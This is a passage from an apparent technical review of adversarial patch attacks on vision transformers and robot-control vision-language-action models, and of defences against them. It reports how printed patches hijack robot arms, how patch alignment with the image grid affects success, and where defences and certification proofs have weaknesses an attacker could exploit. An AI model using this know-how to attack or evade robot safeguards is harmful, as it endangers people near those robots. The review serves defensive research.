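| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-oft | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

The patch transfers well to close relatives of OpenVLA-7B but barely affects π0, which differs in design and training. With the patch trained on real video, OpenVLA-oft's success rate fell from 61.5% to 20.75% when Lu and colleagues enlarged the patch from 5% to 10% of the image.

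This patch was trained at random positions, but the simulator tests used positions fixed in advance for each group of tasks. Only a small test on a real robot varied the position. Lu and colleagues repeated three tasks three times each, moving the patch between trials, and the robot failed every time. They conclude that the attack is insensitive to location. The result gives that conclusion some support, but they describe the test as qualitative, and so few positions cannot rule out that the attack fails at some grid offsets.

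*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) shows more clearly that a printed patch, rather than a chance failure, controls the arm. When someone held the patch in the camera's view while the robot was putting a slice of bread into a basket, the arm took the attacker's chosen action and then stayed still. It resumed the task when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch came back. The paper also gives a figure of 79.3% for "physical patches" under black-box access. This probably comes from a simulator, because the failure rate listed without a patch is 23.5%, exactly the simulator average that Taowen Wang and colleagues report.

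Two other studies counted how often real robots completed a task with and without the attack. Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran 50 trials in each condition with an 18 cm printed patch. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used an adversarial object in front of a two-armed Aloha robot. The task success rates, in per cent, were:

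| Study | Victim | Task | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA-7B | put a bottle into a pot | 72 | 12 |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA-7B | move a toy tiger to another bowl | 58 | 8 |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | RDT | grab a roller | 55 | 23 |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | RDT | adjust a bottle | 65 | 28 |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | π0 | grab a roller | 76 | 36 |
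| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | π0 | adjust a bottle | 72 | 35 |

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, the real-world attacks kept 82% to 84% of their simulated effect. The robot arm's movements change which cameras can see the object, but the attack still lowered success by 14.3% to 18.6% when only one camera could see it.

The patch by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues is the most directly relevant to alignment. They made it using only the first frames of a task. In the digital version, the attack finds the 3×3 block of grid cells that receives the most attention and optimises the pixels inside it, so the patch always lines up with the grid. The method they describe includes no random placement. For the physical test, they mounted the print on a rigid stand, roughly facing an overhead camera, and report no attempt to line it up with the grid. OpenVLA's cells are 14 pixels wide, so even a print of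 exactly the right size and angle would have had only a 1 in 196 chance of lining up.

Taken at face value, this is a patch optimised at an aligned position that kept working after printing had almost certainly destroyed the alignment. This would contradict Shao's argument that such patches work only in digital images. The patch may have kept working because its pattern is coarse. In simulation, blurring the whole camera image lowered the attack's average success rate only from 81.0% to 80.2%, and a pattern that survives blurring should also lose less when it shifts by a pixel or two. The patch also had to work across many frames as the arm moved, unlike the single-image patches in the one-pixel test by Gu and colleagues.

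The other possible reason is the board itself. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues report no real-world trials with a harmless print on the same stand, and an unfamiliar object in the workspace can disturb a robot even without an adversarial pattern. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a clean patch raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. An effect of that size could explain part of the fall from 72% to 12%, but not all of it.

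## Defences, and what they assume about where a patch falls

Early attacks on ViTs put a small patch exactly on one grid cell, and some defences still work best in that case. A printed patch can land at any grid offset and cover many cells, and the attacker may have designed it to evade the defence. How well a defence works depends on which of these possibilities its designers allowed for.

### Limiting the weight of one token

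Gu and colleagues proposed smoothed attention as a remedy for attention capture, in which a single token draws most of the attention. It divides every attention score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

α_ij = exp(Z_ij/T) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik/T)

Here Z_ij is the scaled dot product of query i and key j. A higher temperature makes the weights more even. The table shows the share of one query's attention that goes to a patch when each of the patch's tokens has the given score and all other tokens score 0.

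| Score of each patch token | 1 cell, T = 1 | 1 cell, T = 2 | 16 cells, T = 1 | 16 cells, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.1% | 5.9% | 92.9% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 21.8% | 99.6% | 82.8% |

Smoothing greatly weakens a one-cell patch here, but 16 cells still receive most of the attention. An 80-pixel patch fills at least 16 cells wherever it is placed, so smoothed attention probably offers little protection against it. This calculation assumes an idealised layer, and a real patch may not give all of its tokens such high scores.

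Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made ViTs harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely reduced clean accuracy. They plot the gain but don't give numbers. On Swin the improvement was tiny, which they attribute to its architecture. Geometry may be part of the reason, because a 16-pixel patch fills 16 of Swin's four-pixel input cells. If these all lie in one window of 49 tokens, even perfectly uniform attention gives the patch about a third of the window's weight in the first stage.

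Smoothing could also make the attacker's optimisation easier. Ordinary gradient attacks largely fail to exploit attention when a key outside the patch already holds 99% of a query's attention. If the patch is one of 196 tokens that share the remaining 1% equally, raising the softmax temperature T from 1 to 2 increases the slope of the patch's attention weight with respect to its score from about 0.00005 to 0.0015.

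### Finding and altering suspicious tokens or pixels

The defence in *STRAP-ViT* changes a few tokens before they reach the first attention layer and needs no retraining. It has four steps:

1. Apply a softmax to the entries of each token, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. Compare the result with the average for the same grid position over clean images. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
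3. Select the K tokens that differ most, with K between 2 and 8.
4. Alter each selected token with a random sequence of up to three operations: limiting its length, shrinking it towards a fixed point, and applying another softmax.

On ImageNet, the defence lowered ViT-B/16's clean accuracy only from 80.5% to 80.1%. Its accuracy under attack, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Patch side in pixels | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
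|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 40 | 3.6 | 78.8 |
| Brown and colleagues | 50 | 1.2 | 78.3 |
| LaVAN | 40 | 7.4 | 79.2 |
| LaVAN | 50 | 0.3 | 78.5 |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9 | 77.2 |
| GDPA | 50 | 12.9 | 76.1 |

These patches are 40 or 50 pixels wide, so none of them can line up fully with the grid. The paper doesn't give their positions or break the results down by grid offset. A 40-pixel patch touches between 9 and 16 cells, depending on where it falls. The stated aim is to alter enough tokens to cover half of the patch, but the smallest setting of two tokens covers at most 32% of a 40-pixel patch.

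The paper also tests an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and optimises the patch through all three operations. Accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline. This result is encouraging, but the paper gives few details of the attack, and a stronger optimiser might reduce accuracy further.

Some of the results contain errors. Three of the four rows for an attack with several patches repeat the GDPA results exactly, and one top-5 accuracy is 100.3%. The paper also ranks its 78.8% above the 62.1% of PatchCleanser, a certified defence, although 78.8% is accuracy against one particular attack and 62.1% is guaranteed accuracy against every patch of a given size.

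Filtered-ViT, by Khanal and colleagues, instead replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, then blends the three results. The filtered image goes to Smoothed-ViT, a voting-based defence explained in the next part. Against one LaVAN patch covering 1% of the image, robust accuracy was 53.2% with the filter and 43.8% for Smoothed-ViT alone. With four such patches, the figures were 46.3% and 31.2%.

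Khanal and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an undefended ViT under the same attack, and they did not test patches designed to survive the filter. Their robust accuracy counts a correct answer only if it wins the vote by a wide margin. The reported clean accuracy falls from 85.1% to 67.5% as a single patch grows from 1% to 4% of the image, which is odd because clean images contain no patch.

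Every patch was placed in a corner of the image. A 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so the four corners give only four of the 256 possible offsets on a 16-pixel grid. The filter works the same way at every offset, so its weakness is more likely to be coarse patterns, which also survive printing best. A 7-pixel window fits entirely inside a patch this size, and the median of patch pixels is still a patch colour.

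### Guarantees for every position

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer, wherever the patch lies and whatever it contains. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is correct and the proof holds.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, obtained a guarantee of patch robustness by voting. They blacked out everything except a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and had the model classify what was left. They repeated this with strips starting at each of the 224 pixel columns, wrapping around at the edge, and chose the class with the most votes.

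A patch can change only the votes of strips that it overlaps. If the patch is m pixels wide and the strips are b pixels wide, the number of such strips is at most

Δ = m + b − 1

In the worst case, the patch moves Δ votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, Δ is 50, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes out of 224.

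The patch's position does not appear in the formula because a strip starts at every pixel. An unaligned patch touches more grid cells than an aligned one, but this gives the attacker no additional votes. The blackout happens before the patch embedding, so if a strip misses the patch, none of its tokens contains a patch pixel. The results on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

| Model inside the defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
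|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |

The ViTs do better because they classify mostly blacked-out images more accurately. They are also faster, since they can skip tokens whose cells are completely black.

A patch's position matters when the defender uses fewer strips to save time. Using only every tenth strip cuts ViT-B's time for 1,024 images from 31.5 seconds to 3.2. Away from the image's edges, a 1% patch (about 23 pixels wide) then overlaps four or five strips, depending on where it falls. A 2% patch overlaps five. The proof has to allow for five in both cases, which probably explains why Salman and colleagues report the same certified accuracy, 36.9%, for both sizes.

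The grid matters more if a defence hides whole tokens. *PatchCensor* (2021) describes running the ViT many times, blocking attention to different tokens each time, so that at least one run excludes the patch. If all the runs agree, the patch cannot have determined the answer. A patch of side m pixels can touch up to ⌈(m − 1)/16⌉ + 1 cells along each axis. A 32-pixel patch can therefore touch nine cells, compared with four when it is aligned, so the defender must block 3×3 cells at a time. Blocks of 2×2 cells would exclude the patch only when it is aligned, and an attacker could break the guarantee by moving the patch one pixel along each axis.

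PatchCleanser masks the image in two rounds, using a set of masks that is certain to include one covering the whole patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Suppose the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is added, the mask that covers it restores the correct answer, and a second mask doesn't change that answer. If a different first mask leaves the patch visible and the model answers wrongly, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer, which exposes the error. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's ImageNet results as 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy for a 2% patch anywhere in the image.

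Certified accuracy depends heavily on how well the model handles masked images. On German traffic signs, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images with one CNN and 4.8% with another, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Training the CNNs on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The undefended CNNs had still classified 70.0% to 80.7% of images correctly when attacked with actual patches, so low certified accuracy does not mean that attacks usually succeed.

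*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy for ViT-B/16 than PatchCleanser, 75.5% with a 2% patch, but its proof appears to have a gap. The defence uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch. If the model's predictions on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly k votes, that class wins. Otherwise the majority wins. An attacker could design the patch so that the model also classifies correctly one image whose mask doesn't cover the patch. The true class then has k + 1 votes, so the rule for exactly k votes no longer applies and a wrong majority can win. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore the safer figure.

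PatchCleanser's proof starts from a clean image, but a defender in the field doesn't know whether the camera's image is clean, and these percentages don't reflect that uncertainty. If a patch has already changed the answer, the masked and unmasked answers disagree and the test for a certificate fails. Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks to certify answers on patched images too, and report 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

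None of the pixel-based guarantees requires the patch to line up with the image grid, but all of them hold only up to a certain patch size. Published ImageNet results mostly cover patches of 1% to 3% of the image, whereas G-Patches cover 4.6% to 12.8%. With the 19-pixel strips used by Salman and colleagues, an 80-pixel patch overlaps 98 strips, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 196 of 224 votes for the guarantee to hold. An attacker can also exceed the size limit by printing a larger patch, and a patch that starts within the limit may exceed it as the camera gets closer.

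### Shifting the image before classification

A defence that needs less computation is to shift the whole image by a few random pixels before classifying it. If the shift is between 0 and 15 pixels on each axis, the patch stays at the same place in the scene but its grid offset becomes random. A patch tuned to one offset has a 1 in 256 chance of landing at that offset.

The evidence suggests that shifting the whole image would work well against a patch aligned to one grid cell. In tests by Gu and colleagues, moving the patch by one pixel disabled almost every one-cell patch. They kept the image still, whereas this defence moves the image and patch together, so the effect might differ. But in the SmoothShift experiments on vision-language models, the adversarial noise moved with the image, and most shifts weakened the attack considerably.

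Shifting the image at random should do little against a patch trained at random positions. Shao trained and tested G-Patch that way, so a random shift leaves the distribution of offsets from the grid unchanged, and the 80-pixel patch should still succeed about 97% of the time on ViT-B/16. Classifying several shifted copies and taking a vote would help only if the patch failed at many offsets. The 48-pixel patch, which rarely succeeded, might fail that often, but the 80-pixel patch does not.

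An attacker who knows that the defender shifts the image can train the patch on the same shifts. If the defender moves the image by at most two pixels in each direction, the patch needs to work at only 25 offsets. Attackers usually train patches for printing on larger random shifts anyway.

Shifting images by a small random amount seems to reduce accuracy on clean images only modestly. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports a much harsher test, a search for the most damaging combination of a shift of up to 16 pixels and a rotation of up to 30 degrees. ViTs with 16-pixel cells were no more vulnerable than ResNets, although ViTs with larger cells tended to be.

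The closest existing defence is PatchShift, from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*. It shifts and crops the image to break the alignment between an attack and the grid of DINOv2, a ViT. A second stage then cleans up the model's internal features. The paper studies anomaly detection, so its results do not show how well shifting protects a classifier from a patch. A direct test would compare an aligned, image-specific patch with a G-Patch on the same ViT, with and without random shifts.

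### Defences for robot-control models

Robot-control models are harder to protect because a patch can stay in view for a whole task. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into individual features, to find a feature that becomes active when a patch is visible. The defence weakens this feature only when a simple detector finds a patch. Detecting the patch and weakening the feature both use averages over all tokens, so neither step requires the patch to be at a particular position.

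Horiba and colleagues tested the defence in a simulator with a universal patch for each of two models. The task success rates, in per cent, were:

| Patch visible | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defended | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| in 3 short intervals | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| in 10 short intervals | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
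| throughout | 12.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Of the four gains under intermittent attack, only the rise from 26.0% to 32.4% is larger than chance would usually produce in 500 runs. The defence did not help when the patch stayed in view, as a printed patch left on the table would. The detector flagged every frame with a random-noise patch but only 5.74% of those with a plain white one. It may therefore respond to noisy texture in general, in which case it could miss a smoother adversarial patch.

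RECLAIM, by Zhu and colleagues, locates the patch by looking for regions that keep attracting the model's attention over time, discounting those occupied by the robot's arm and gripper. It then tries edits such as blurring a region or filling it in from its surroundings. It favours edits that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next movement.

Without a patch or a defence, OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its simulated tasks. Four kinds of patch attack reduced this to between 0% and 8.75%, and RECLAIM raised it to between 38.33% and 54.58%. Against the attack by Taowen Wang and colleagues that pushes movements away from the correct ones, success rose from 0% to 52.92%. On another model, NORA, success rose only from 37.08% to 40.12%.

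On clean images, RECLAIM barely changed OpenVLA's overall success rate but lowered its success rate on long tasks from 50% to 30%. It also roughly doubled the average time per control step, to 549 milliseconds. Most steps take no longer than before, but every twentieth includes a full search that takes almost six seconds.

Zhu and colleagues made the patches before applying the defence, so the attacker did not adapt to it. The patches were 50 pixels wide and stayed at fixed positions in the background, with three positions for each starting scene. That placement suits RECLAIM, which relies on attention that persists in one place and discounts attention on the robot. Zhu and colleagues did not test a patch stuck to the moving arm, which would violate both assumptions.
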